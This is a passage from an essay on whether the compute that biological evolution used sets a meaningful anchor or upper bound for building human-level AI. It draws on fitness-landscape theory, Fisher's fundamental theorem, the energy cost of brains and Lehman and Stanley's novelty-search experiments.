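A simple calculation partly supports both men. In what theorists call a house-of-cards landscape, every genotype is assigned a fitness at random. If genotypes have L sites with two possible variants at each, a genotype has a 1/(L+1) chance of being a peak, meaning that it is fitter than all L of its neighbours. The proportion of peaks therefore falls as sites are added, as Fisher thought, but the number of genotypes, 2^L, grows much faster. With 20 sites there are about a million genotypes and 50,000 peaks, and each further site nearly doubles the number of peaks. Whether real populations get stuck therefore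 depends on how real genes interact, which neither man could measure.

### How long one valley takes to cross

Suppose two mutations each reduce fitness by a fraction s on their own, but together raise it by a fraction b. The population has N members with one copy of each gene, reproduces without sex, and mutates at each site with probability μ per birth. If the valley is deep enough for selection to notice, the crossing goes like this:

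1. Each generation, mutation creates about Nμ new carriers of each harmful mutation, and selection removes a fraction s of the existing ones. These balance at Nμ/s carriers of each, or 2Nμ/s in all.
2. Each carrier's offspring has a probability μ of acquiring the other mutation, so about 2Nμ²/s double mutants appear per generation.
3. Most new double mutants die out by bad luck. Each has a probability of about 2b of spreading to the whole population.

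The average wait, in generations, is therefore

T ≈ s / (4Nμ²b).

The table uses μ = 10^-8, close to the human rate per DNA letter, and b = 1%.

| Population | Cost of each mutation alone | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1% | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| 10^6 | 1% | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 10^9 | 1% | 2.5 × 10^6 |
| 10^4 | 0.001% | about 5 × 10^7 |

The wait in the first row is longer than the history of life, even at one generation a year. The last row needs a different calculation, because a fitness reduction of 0.001% is too small for selection to act on effectively in a population of 10,000. One of the harmful mutations spreads through the whole population by drift, and the second then completes the pair. Small populations can drift across shallow valleys, as Wright hoped, but not deep ones. The width of a valley matters even more than its depth. If the benefit needs three mutations instead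 of two, and any one or two of them reduce fitness by 1%, the wait is about 300,000 times longer.

On a smooth landscape, each of L sites has a better variant that always helps, so L steps lead from the worst genotype to the top. Suppose there are 100 sites and each better variant raises fitness by 1%. The population of 10,000 that would wait 250 billion generations to cross its one valley would finish this entire climb in about 2.6 million generations. A blind search would face 2^100 genotypes, or about 10^30. Selection avoids that search because each better variant helps on its own, as in the safe whose dials click at the right digit.

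### Landscapes that are hard to climb

Most theorists work with landscapes somewhere between smooth and random. The best-known family is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues introduced in 1987. In its name N is the number of genes, written L here because N already stands for population size. The contribution of each gene to fitness depends on its own variant and on the variants of K other genes, and a random draw sets the contribution for each possible combination. Fitness is the average,

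F = (1/L) × Σ fᵢ(gene i and its K partners).

When K is 0, the genes act independently and there is one peak. When K is L−1, every gene affects every other, and the result is the house-of-cards landscape. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review for cancer researchers, reports that for a fixed K the expected number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of genes. It also reports that populations take fewer steps before getting stuck as K increases, but that K alone does not determine how a population will fare.

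Computer scientists have found that reaching even a minor peak can take too long. They distinguish tasks whose duration grows as a power of L, such as L², from those whose duration grows exponentially, such as 2^L. At L = 100, L² is ten thousand steps and 2^L is about 10^30. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved that once K is 2 or more, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to any peak is exponentially long. Under a standard assumption in computer science, every evolutionary process, including one that can go downhill, fails to find even a minor peak quickly on some of these landscapes.

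Kaznatcheev developed the argument in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, he compares these landscapes to a maze in which a population keeps improving without ever arriving. He argues that this fits long-running laboratory experiments, in which selection weakens only slowly. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), a project to simulate his landscapes, cites Richard Lenski's *E. coli* experiment as an example of such open-ended evolution.

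Later papers looked for the simplest landscapes on which climbing is slow. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) explains that a landscape can have a single peak, with a short path to it from everywhere, and still be hard for a process that cannot tell which uphill step to take. *Exponential Steepest Ascent from Valued Constraint Graphs of Pathwidth Four* (2024) constructs landscapes where always taking the steepest step makes the climb exponentially long, although a short path is fairly easy to find by ignoring that rule. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) concerns landscapes on which every path from some starting point is exponentially long, even though genes interact in quite a simple pattern.

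These proofs concern worst cases, so they show that hard landscapes exist but not that real ones are hard. They also concern reaching a fitness peak, and the compute-budget argument doesn't depend on the human brain being one. A population that never reaches a peak might still become very intelligent as it climbs.

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied a question more relevant to the anchor, which is how long a population takes to discover a function it lacks entirely. In their simplest case, one DNA sequence L letters long is the target, any sequence similar enough to it also works, and all others are equally useless, so selection gives no guidance until the population reaches a sequence that works. A random sequence matches the target at about a quarter of its positions, since DNA has four letters, and random mutation keeps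 pulling the population back towards that level of similarity. The search is fast if the function tolerates errors at three quarters of the positions, but the expected time grows exponentially with L if it tolerates any smaller fraction.

A search can be hopeless even if a gene tolerates many errors. If a gene of 1,000 letters works with half of them wrong, about one sequence in 10^64 will work. Bacteria that divide every twenty or thirty minutes have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began, and at their present numbers would have produced fewer than 10^45 cells. Mathematicians and biologists argued over calculations like these in 1966. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that running many independent searches at once does not make success feasible when they start far from the target. Sexual recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the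 sequence.

Functional genes of this length exist, so something must have made them easier for evolution to find. The proposed explanation is that evolution starts from a similar sequence. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, the spare copy may be only a few mutations from a new function, and duplication can keep supplying such copies. If a spare copy of 1,000 letters is two mutations away, a random pair of changes has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of being the right one. Most copies mutate away from the target and never gain the new function, but a large population can easily make that many attempts. How hard it is to find a new gene therefore depends largely on what the population already has, which an engineer starting from nothing would lack.

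### Ridges, and landscapes that biologists have measured

John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, suggested in 1970 that proteins evolve as in the word game that turns WORD into GENE one letter at a time, with a real word at every stage: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Dietrich and Skipper explain that this requires enough of the proteins one change away from a given protein to work at least as well as it does. They need not work better, because a population can drift among genotypes of equal fitness until it reaches a fitter one.

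In *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, Gavrilets traces this interest in neutral change partly to Wright's ideas about differences with no adaptive value, which Motoo Kimura later expanded. In the 1990s, Gavrilets himself showed how easily equally fit genotypes form connected networks. Suppose each genotype is viable at random with probability p and has L neighbours. Once pL exceeds 1, meaning that a viable genotype has more than one viable neighbour on average, a large share of the viable genotypes form a single network across the whole space. If L is 1,000, this happens when slightly more than one genotype in a thousand is viable. He called such landscapes "holey" because they resemble a flat sheet full of holes more than a mountain range. They support Fisher's guess about ridges, although selection cannot guide a population along a level path.

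Real molecules have more structure than this. In 2022 Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert studied computer models of how RNA folds, how proteins fold and how proteins assemble into complexes. Many sequences produce the same shape, so they assigned fitness at random to shapes instead of sequences. Even with random fitness, populations could get from almost any shape to the fittest one without crossing a valley. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, show that the expected ruggedness depends on how large the connected sets of sequences with the same shape are and how many different shapes lie one mutation away from each set. The reason is the same as in the house of cards. A set with 1,000 neighbouring shapes is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them, which happens about one time in a thousand.

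The largest experimental test came from Papkou and colleagues in 2023. They edited nine letters of DNA in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, and measured how well the bacteria grew in the drug with nearly all of the 262,144 (4^9) possible combinations. The landscape was very rugged, with 514 peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. Chance heavily influenced which peak a population reached.

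Earlier experiments on enzymes were less encouraging, because selection could follow only a small fraction of the possible orders of mutation. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes*, pointed out that those experiments covered a tiny part of the landscape. They computed complete landscapes for a model of protein folding, and found that both the model landscapes and the experimental ones were much smoother than random landscapes. Even a small fraction of the possible orders can also be a large number. Ten mutations can occur in 3.6 million orders, and if only one in a thousand of those increases fitness at every step, selection can still follow about 3,600.

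This evidence favours easy landscapes over hard ones, but only for short molecules in one environment. Nobody has measured anything comparable for a brain, in which thousands of genes act through years of growth and learning.

### Objections to the picture itself

Some biologists and philosophers of biology think the landscape is the wrong picture. In his 1986 biography of Wright, the historian William Provine complained that Wright had used it for two different things. In one version, each point is an individual's genotype. In the other, each point is a population, described by how common each gene variant is, and the height is the population's average fitness. Only the second gives a continuous surface, because there is nothing halfway between two genotypes that differ by one mutation. The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan argued in 2008 that biologists should drop the metaphor, because computers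 can now handle the mathematical models directly and intuitions about hills mislead people about spaces with thousands of dimensions.

Dietrich and Skipper describe a case that shows how much a population's place on a landscape can depend on the method of calculation. In 1960 Richard Lewontin and Michael White used survival data from Australian grasshoppers to calculate a landscape of 441 points, based on the frequencies of two chromosome variants. The real populations were always on a saddle, a point like a mountain pass, from which selection should quickly have moved them. In 1972 another biologist recalculated the landscape by a different method and found the populations on peaks.

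A fitness landscape can also change over time. One frame of Wright's 1932 diagram showed a population following a peak as its environment changed, and Parks and colleagues call landscapes of this kind "seascapes". Such changes can remove an obstacle to reaching another peak. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1944 that early horses occupied a peak for eating leaves, while a separate peak for eating grass was unoccupied. In his account, the two peaks moved closer together as horses and their teeth grew larger, until some horses could cross. A population may also follow a moving peak without ever reaching it.

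Organisms cause some of this movement themselves. Beavers build dams, and selection then favours beavers that do well in ponds. An animal's fitness can also depend on what others of its species do. A tree gets more light by growing taller than its neighbours, but if all the trees grow taller, each must grow extra wood and gets no more light than before. Average fitness has then fallen even though selection acted throughout. A fixed landscape of genotypes cannot represent this, because the fitness of each genotype depends on the genotypes of the rest of the population.

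A fitness landscape shows which variants would be fit, but not how often development produces them. *Putting the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis to the Test* (Chiu and Laland, 2021) reports on a programme of 22 projects based on the idea that development steers evolution. One prediction is that inherited variation is biased, often towards useful and well-integrated variants, whereas the traditional expectation is no bias. Experiments found that dung beetle horns evolved from the same developmental machinery as wings, so the horns did not have to evolve from scratch. Two reviews of published studies also found that populations often diverge along the same lines as the changes their environment could already produce in individual ancestors. The programme's leaders advocate the idea, and they acknowledge that other biologists dispute how much of it is new. But the basic point about variation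 is easy to accept for brains. A mutation that prolongs cell division in an embryo can produce more neurons, and normal growth will wire up many of them without further mutations.

### What ruggedness does to the total

If Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is read as an estimate, these results don't change it. The figure already includes all the computation done by animals' neurons, even in lineages that spent fifty million years stuck on a peak. The same is true of the smaller total for the human line. Multiplying either figure by a factor for ruggedness would count the time spent stuck twice. A mostly smooth landscape wouldn't reduce either figure, because the time still passed.

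Waiting times for rare events vary a great deal, and a population has about a 10% chance of crossing a fitness valley in a tenth of the average time. If our ancestors' progress depended on one or two such crossings, the time it took is a poor guide to how long the next population would need.

Valleys also weaken one reason for lowering the anchor, which was that an engineer could use a much smaller population than nature did. Multiply the waiting time for a deep valley by the population, and N cancels out:

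N × T ≈ s / (4μ²b).

With the values used above, the crossing takes about 2.5 × 10^15 lives, whether they are spread over a few generations or many. A smaller population reduces the computation needed for shallow valleys, which are crossed by drift after a wait that hardly depends on N, but not for deep ones. An engineer has better options than shrinking the population. Raising the mutation rate tenfold cuts the number of lives a hundredfold, as long as the extra mutations elsewhere do not ruin too many candidates. A program can also keep some inferior candidates alive or make two changes at once, neither of which a wild population can do deliberately.

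### Does the anchor leave out the space of brain designs?

Jennifer Lin doubts that the anchor sets a bound, because nobody knows how to give a computer a searchable space of brain designs like evolution's. Ahuja and Schmidt quote her reasons for thinking that evolution's space was much larger than the space of AI algorithms in 2020. Brains mix feedforward and feedback connections in complicated ways, the rules by which their activity changes seem more complex, and their architecture can change during life. She proposed estimating the size of evolution's space and then calculating how much compute various algorithms would need to search it, with exhaustive search as an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt concluded that the objection should raise the anchor, but could not say by how much.

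The difficulty of a search depends far more on how genotypes connect to one another than on how many there are. The number of possible genotypes for the human genome's three billion letters is 1.8 billion digits long, so a limit based on exhaustive search would be useless. The smooth landscape of 100 sites has 10^30 genotypes, yet a population climbs it in 100 steps.

This suggests a stronger version of Lin's point. If the labels on the smooth landscape are shuffled, each genotype codes for a design picked at random. The same designs exist with the same fitness, and testing one takes as many FLOP as before. But a single mutation now leads to an unrelated design, so the population climbs a few steps and gets stuck, and finding the best design takes something like 10^30 trials. An engineer who matches evolution's computation but not the way genes encode brains therefore has no guarantee of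 matching its results. This makes evolution's computation less reliable as an upper bound, and there is no obvious factor by which to raise the bound to correct for this.

A 2026 simulation study, *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, comes close to testing this on a small scale. It compares ten sets of rules for which RNA letters can pair, each of which gives a different way for a sequence to encode a folded shape. For each set, the researchers generated 200 random fitness landscapes and started 1,000 populations on each. With the natural rules and two of the alternatives, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness on average. Three more sets gave over 70%, and the other four did worse. The encoding therefore matters, but the natural one is not the only one that works well. However, all ten encodings are variations on one kind of chemistry,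 and they differ from each other much less than a genome differs from a program that specifies a neural network.

A forecaster who means the upper bound literally can reply that the engineer should also copy nature's encoding by simulating DNA and the growth of embryos. The engineer would then have the same fitness landscape as evolution, and Lin's objection would no longer apply. But simulating development adds computation, most of which the neuron count omits, and requires knowledge of how embryos develop that biologists do not yet have.

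Engineers' attempts to evolve network designs fit both sides of the argument. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) describes an experiment that started from simple networks and needed no expert input once it was running. However, its building blocks were earlier human inventions such as convolutions, which apply the same small filter across a whole image. The team then combined evolution with hand design to get a smaller, more manageable search space. So evolution can work in a space that people supply, at least for recognising images, but it worked partly because people supplied that space. Pope notes that AI developers have since found it more productive to use their computation to train one large model than to compare millions of small ones with slightly different designs. That makes the missing search space less of a practical obstacle,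 but the objection still applies to an upper bound that assumes a successful evolutionary search.

A reader who commented on *a review of the bio anchors report*, the post in which Lin shared her critique, described the disagreement over how likely the search is to fail as one of intuition. The brain might have some special architecture outside the range of current algorithms, which an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. The commenter put Lin's probability for this at about 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and thought 5% was generous. Work on landscapes gives some reason to think that searches succeed more often than Wright feared, but we can't use it to decide between those probabilities. To do that, someone would have to measure how often a small random change to the instructions for building a brain, or to an engineer's substitute for them, produces something slightly better.

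## What was evolution optimizing, if not intelligence?

Measuring how often a small change makes a brain slightly better requires a definition of "better". An engineer would mean more intelligent, but in nature it means leaving more descendants, and a mutation that makes an animal cleverer can leave it with fewer. A biologist could therefore object that intelligence was never evolution's goal, so evolutionary history doesn't show how much computation is needed to produce it. Similarly, the combined wages of every craftsman who lived before 1700 are not the cost of inventing the steam engine, even though the steam engine came out of their work.

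People who make this objection may be claiming that selection favours reproduction rather than intelligence, that selection does not reliably maximize even fitness, or that much of evolution does not result from selection. Each claim has different consequences for the anchor.

### What a brain costs

It matters that selection favours reproduction because greater intelligence does not reliably lead to more offspring. One reason is that brains use a lot of energy. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, while other vertebrates use between 2 and 10% of their energy on their brains.

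The brain can use an even larger share of a very small animal's energy. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of living brains from eleven ant species. The brain accounted for 6% of resting metabolism in the species with the largest workers and 38% in those with the smallest. Brains did not use more energy in species with larger colonies, which presumably have a more complex social life. The more recently evolved species tended to have brains that used less energy per gram, which suggests that selection in this group acted on the brain's energy use.

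Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can also delay maturity, and that learning ability is worth little to an animal that will probably be eaten before it can use what it learns.

These demands help explain which animals have large brains. Relative to body size, vertebrate brains vary more than a hundredfold, and biologists often attribute the differences to how much a species' diet or social life rewards intelligence. But Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) point out in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* that even the birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains for their size than fish whose diets and social lives are more complex.

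They tested whether the ability to meet a brain's energy needs explains the pattern better. A young animal has to grow its brain and body at the same time, which is easier if its parents supply enough energy for it to start life large. A cold-blooded animal's brain also takes a growing share of its energy as its body cools. Across 2,580 species, those with larger newborns tended to have larger brains in birds, mammals, and sharks and their relatives, but not in the other classes. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies tended to have larger brains, and the two effects reinforced each other. These are correlations, but they suggest that many lineages stayed small-brained because they couldn't supply the energy for larger brains. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports a similar trade-off among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, where species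 with larger brains have smaller guts and invest more in their eggs and young.

Breeding experiments can separate cause from correlation. A team in Sweden bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their body length. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so the team let each pair produce young first, then bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest relative brain sizes. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, the large- and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. The large-brained lines had smaller guts and fewer young.

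Larger brains also had benefits. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that large-brained females learned better, which other biologists had challenged. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that a larger brain helped females survive, but not males. So even within one species, in one environment, a larger brain can be worth having for some individuals and not for others.

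Brains can shrink when the benefit of a large brain falls. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on the Balearic Islands without predators and had a brain about half as big as those of mainland relatives of similar size. A smaller brain used less energy, which left the animal more for surviving food shortages.

For most of the 600 million years in Cotra's total, selection pushed brain size both up and down, and in most lineages brain size settled at a modest level. This is a good reason to doubt that 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the compute needed to produce intelligence.

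### Fisher's theorem and falling fitness

The obvious answer to the question of what evolution was optimizing is fitness. In 1930 Ronald Fisher published a result that seems to support this answer. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. In words, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. In symbols, for one generation,

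change in w̄ due to selection = V_A / w̄,

where w̄ is average fitness. V_A, the additive genetic variance, is the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up the average effects of the genes each individual carries. A variance is never negative, so average fitness apparently can't fall.

For forty years other geneticists could not work out how Fisher had derived this, and they knew of cases in which average fitness does fall. Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, resolved the puzzle by showing that Fisher meant only part of the change. In the notation of Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the total is

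Δw̄ = Σ bᵢ Δpᵢ + Σ pᵢ′ Δbᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the frequency of a gene variant, pᵢ′ is its frequency in the next generation, and bᵢ is its average effect on fitness. One of the b terms is a baseline that all individuals share. The sum on the left is the change that would occur if gene frequencies shifted while the genes' effects stayed fixed, and Fisher's theorem is about this sum alone. Fisher assigned the other sum to changes in the "environment", which he took to include the effects of genes on one another.

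A small example shows how the two parts can conflict. Suppose some microbes release an enzyme that digests food for every cell nearby. Each cell's fitness is 1 plus half the fraction of cells that produce the enzyme, minus 0.1 if the cell is itself a producer. If half the cells are producers, producers have a fitness of 1.15, the others have 1.25, and the average is 1.20. In the next generation, only 47.9% are producers. By Fisher's measure, selection has raised average fitness by 0.002. But the loss of enzyme lowers every cell's fitness by 0.010, so average fitness falls by 0.008. If this continues, the producers disappear and average fitness falls to 1, while a population of only producers would have an average of 1.4.

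Price concluded that average fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Selection adapts a population to the conditions of a moment ago, and conditions keep changing. Fisher knew this. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to an equation for the total change that Fisher published ten pages after the theorem:

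dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

M is average fitness, measured as a growth rate, and W is its additive genetic variance. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding. In the long run, D and M/C have to cancel most of the gain from selection. If selection raised fitness by 10% every generation and nothing opposed it, fitness would be almost 14,000 times higher after a hundred generations. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes a passage in which Fisher says that the evolution of other species probably did more to cancel such gains than changes in climate did. A rabbit population that evolves resistance to a virus gains little if the virus evolves too. Much of the selection in Cotra's 600 million years was of this kind, and it prevented decline.

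### The dispute over maximization

The mathematician Warren Ewens took up Price's reading in 1989 and also emphasised that the part of the change Fisher isolated is not the part that selection causes, because selection changes gene frequencies, which can in turn alter the genes' effects. In the microbe example, selection caused the whole change, including the loss of enzyme.

Average fitness can also fall when no individual's fitness depends on what others do, which Wright's image of a population climbing a hill doesn't account for. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran analysed selection on two genes at once. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarises his results as showing that average fitness can decrease from one generation to the next, and that the points where a population stops changing are not generally peaks of average fitness. The cause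 is sexual reproduction. Suppose variants A and B work well together, as do a and b, but mixed pairs halve fitness. If half the population is AB, half is ab, and they mate at random, a quarter of their offspring will be mixed when the genes are inherited independently, and average fitness falls from 1 to 0.875. Mating then keeps producing mixed individuals as selection removes them.

The zoologist Alan Grafen thinks critics ask too much of the theorem. Darwin argued that selection is an improving process, and expressing this mathematically requires separating selection from everything else that happens to a population. Grafen considers Fisher's partial change a natural way to do so, and complains that its opponents have offered no alternative. His Formal Darwinism project connects changes in gene frequency to the idea that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their fitness.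 Under certain assumptions, he proved that every individual has the best available phenotype if and only if selection has nothing to act on and no available phenotype could do better. *The purpose of adaptation* takes a similar view, but adds that organisms can look as if their purpose is to maximize fitness without necessarily achieving it.

Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that these results do not establish that evolution leads to optimal organisms. Suppose the best phenotype requires one copy each of variants A and B, and every individual has it. Selection has nothing to act on, but when these individuals mate, only half their offspring inherit one copy of each, so the optimal population lasts a single generation. A population can also remain stable indefinitely while many of its members are far from optimal. This can happen with sickle-cell anaemia,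 because one copy of the gene protects against malaria and two cause disease. Grafen acknowledges such cases. His proofs also assume that there is no mutation, but mutation could eventually produce a gene that gives protection without the disease.

The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed preserving the theorem's biological meaning by reading Fisher's partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that this preserves very little of that meaning, because if the environment includes the frequencies of other genes, selection can't act without changing the environment wherever genes interact. Frank, who has written about the theorem for decades, sees no resolution between people who find Fisher's separation misleading and those who find it useful, and recommends understanding both views.

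Both camps accept that eyes and wings are very well adapted. They disagree about whether theory alone can show that selection will produce such results. Birch suggests looking for conditions under which selection maximizes something, then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. For human intelligence, this would require knowing how selection acted on our ancestors over millions of years.

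This makes the anchor less meaningful, but not clearly too high or too low. If no fixed quantity rose steadily throughout evolution, then 10^41 FLOP does not correspond to a definite amount of progress on any measure. An engineer can avoid this problem by using the same intelligence test in every generation. The problem returns if the engineer scores candidates by how well they compete against each other, because they may get better at beating their current rivals without getting better at anything else.

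### Change without selection

In the 1960s biologists began comparing the proteins of different species and found more change than they could easily attribute to selection. Motoo Kimura estimated in 1968 that a mammalian lineage replaces one letter of its DNA about every two years. Haldane had estimated, based on the cost of selection, about one replacement every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most replacements make no difference to fitness and spread by drift.

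The rate at which this happens is easy to work out. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, mutation produces Nμ new neutral variants per site in each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. The rate of replacement is therefore

Nμ × 1/N = μ.

Cotra's total rises in proportion to the number of animals, but population size cancels out of the rate of neutral evolution, which is no faster in a trillion animals than in a thousand.

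Biologists still argue about how much genetic change is neutral, and the proportion differs between species. But neutral changes in DNA do not imply that drift built the brain. An organ that uses a fifth of the body's energy would be a severe handicap if it did nothing useful, and selection would quickly shrink it. Neutral evolution is therefore a weaker objection to the anchor than the energy that brains need, although it shows that counting genetic changes would measure progress no better than counting neurons.

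In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that some biological traits are side effects of others. They compared these traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorated the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the art. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits and invented a purpose for each. Their examples of side effects included the human chin, which they attributed to two regions of the jaw growing at different rates.

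Some of what forecasters mean by human-level intelligence must be a side effect in this sense. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so the brain can't have evolved for reading, let alone for algebra or programming. These abilities came from a brain that evolved for other tasks. An engineer might also get them as by-products of selecting for something easier, but biologists cannot yet say which tasks produced them.

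### How much selection acted on cognition?

Shulman and Bostrom write that selection for intelligence was only a small portion of total selection, but they give no figure. One might define that portion using Fisher's theorem. If r is the genetic correlation between cognitive ability and fitness, then r² is the share of the additive genetic variance in fitness associated with cognitive ability. With a correlation of 0.1, that share would be 1%.

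Measuring it would be much harder. Biologists have begun to estimate the additive genetic variance in fitness in wild populations, but they would also need cognitive tests and family trees for the same animals. For the anchor, they would need values from hundreds of millions of years ago. The correlation can also be zero even when intelligence is useful, if the genes that improve it reduce fitness in other ways by the same amount. Biologists also can't divide selection up by organ, since many genes that affect the brain affect other parts of the body too.

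Even a precise figure would not translate directly into a saving. It is tempting to think that if 1% of selection acted on cognition, an engineer could do the job with 1% of the effort. But one death can remove harmful genes for immunity, digestion and learning at the same time, so selection on other traits does not use up lives in that simple way. Plant and animal breeders have a standard formula for comparing direct selection on a trait with selection on something correlated with it. If both are equally severe, direct selection is faster by a factor of

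h_c / (r × h_f),

where h_c² and h_f² are the heritabilities of cognition and fitness, meaning the proportions of the differences between individuals that come from the additive effects of their genes. Suppose those are 50% and 5%, and r is 0.1. Direct selection is then about 32 times faster, which is a saving of one and a half orders of magnitude.

A rough comparison with real data gives a larger number. Over the last three million years or so, brains in the human line grew from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, or about 0.0007% per generation if a generation is twenty years. In the guppy experiment, each set of lines changed by roughly 1.5% per generation, about two thousand times as fast. Breeders start by exploiting genetic differences that are already present, so this rate might not last, although it can last for a surprisingly long time. In an experiment that began in Illinois in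 1896, about a hundred generations of selection raised the oil content of maize kernels from around 5% to over 20%.

These calculations are only illustrations, but they suggest that selecting directly would save one to three orders of magnitude. Brain size is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, and in a later test of the guppies it did not predict how they learned. An engineer who selected for size could end up with large brains that were not much smarter.

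### The case for a lower number

A forecaster can accept nearly everything above and use it to defend the anchor. An engineer who selects for intelligence directly can skip most of the selection that acted on other traits in nature. Brains in nature also require food and delay maturity, but an engineer can ignore these drawbacks or decide how much weight to give them.

Shulman and Bostrom describe other ways an engineer could use less computation than evolution did. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and an engineer's program could learn to avoid them. It could also learn from similarities between mutations instead of testing each one independently. And an engineer could arrange intelligence tests in a smooth progression of difficulty, which happens in nature only by accident. Shulman and Bostrom could say only that the total saving might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders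 of magnitude".

Those savings would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is absurd, since a single modern AI chip can perform 10^16 operations in about ten seconds. Shulman and Bostrom considered totals up to about 4 × 10^51, for which a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude is less extraordinary. Even so, a range this wide makes the evolution anchor almost useless as an estimate.

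The upper bound, by contrast, is stronger. Someone who knows only that evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP might worry that engineers will be less efficient. This worry is less likely to come true if evolution was not optimizing for intelligence. On this reasoning, evolution's lack of a goal is a reason to expect the true requirement to be well below the bound.

### When aiming at the goal fails

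This reply assumes that the best way to get something is to select for it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that this is often false for complex goals, because the intermediate steps do not resemble the goal and a search that rewards resemblance will discard them.

*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) describes Lehman and Stanley's best-known experiments, which used simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm changed the small neural networks that controlled the robots. In one version, it favoured robots that finished close to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished. The harder maze had a dead end close to the exit, while the true route led away from it at first. Selection for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search solved it in 39. Choosing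 parents at random solved it in 4, so selecting for closeness was no better than random selection.

Scoring robots by closeness failed because it rewarded them for entering the dead end. Under novelty search, robots quickly explored the dead end and then had to go elsewhere to do anything new. Stanley found the same pattern on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. He bred a picture of a car from one of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face.

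Evolution contains many such steps. Feathers appeared on dinosaurs that could not fly. Two of the bones that carry sound through our middle ears were part of the jaw joint in our reptile-like ancestors. Single-celled organisms had some of the proteins that neurons use for signalling before neurons existed. Much later, our primate ancestors evolved grasping hands for life in trees, and their descendants used them to make tools. A breeder who selected early primates only for reasoning would not have favoured a better grip.

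An engineer doesn't need all of these steps. Warm blood and parental care probably helped our ancestors support large brains, but a computer runs on electricity. Lehman and Stanley's argument depends only on the steps that shaped how the brain works. Nobody knows how many of those there were, or whether they would have raised scores on an intelligence test.

The maze experiments can't settle that. They show that a badly chosen score can be useless, but a score based on the remaining walking distance to the exit would have led the robots straight there, though calculating that distance requires a map. Engineers trying to evolve intelligence have part of a map. They don't know which brain designs lie on the route, but they know that abilities such as memory and imitation came long before algebra, and they can reward those abilities separately. Partial intelligence is also useful and measurable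 in itself, unlike being near the exit of a maze but on the wrong side of a wall. Novelty search usually failed too when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, because robots could keep doing something new by wandering off into empty space.

The argument does mean that a forecaster can't claim both the full reduction in compute and the full security of the upper bound. Evolution's success is evidence that selection for reproduction in a varied world can lead to intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that selection for test scores can, and the reduction comes from selecting for test scores instead of reproduction. An engineer could try selecting for test scores first and fall back on nature's method if that failed. Even if the failed attempt used 10^41 FLOP, starting again would only double the total, which is trivial given the anchor's other uncertainties. But falling back would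 require a simulated world in which organisms that merely survive and reproduce face problems varied enough to produce the intermediate steps.

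## Would human-level intelligence evolve again?

The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP assumes that rerunning animal evolution once would produce human-level intelligence. The fact that evolution produced it on Earth does not show that one run is usually enough. If only one in a thousand planets with simple animals goes on to produce human-level intelligence, an engineer would need a thousand runs on average, which would take 10^44 FLOP. A 95% chance of success would take about three times as much.

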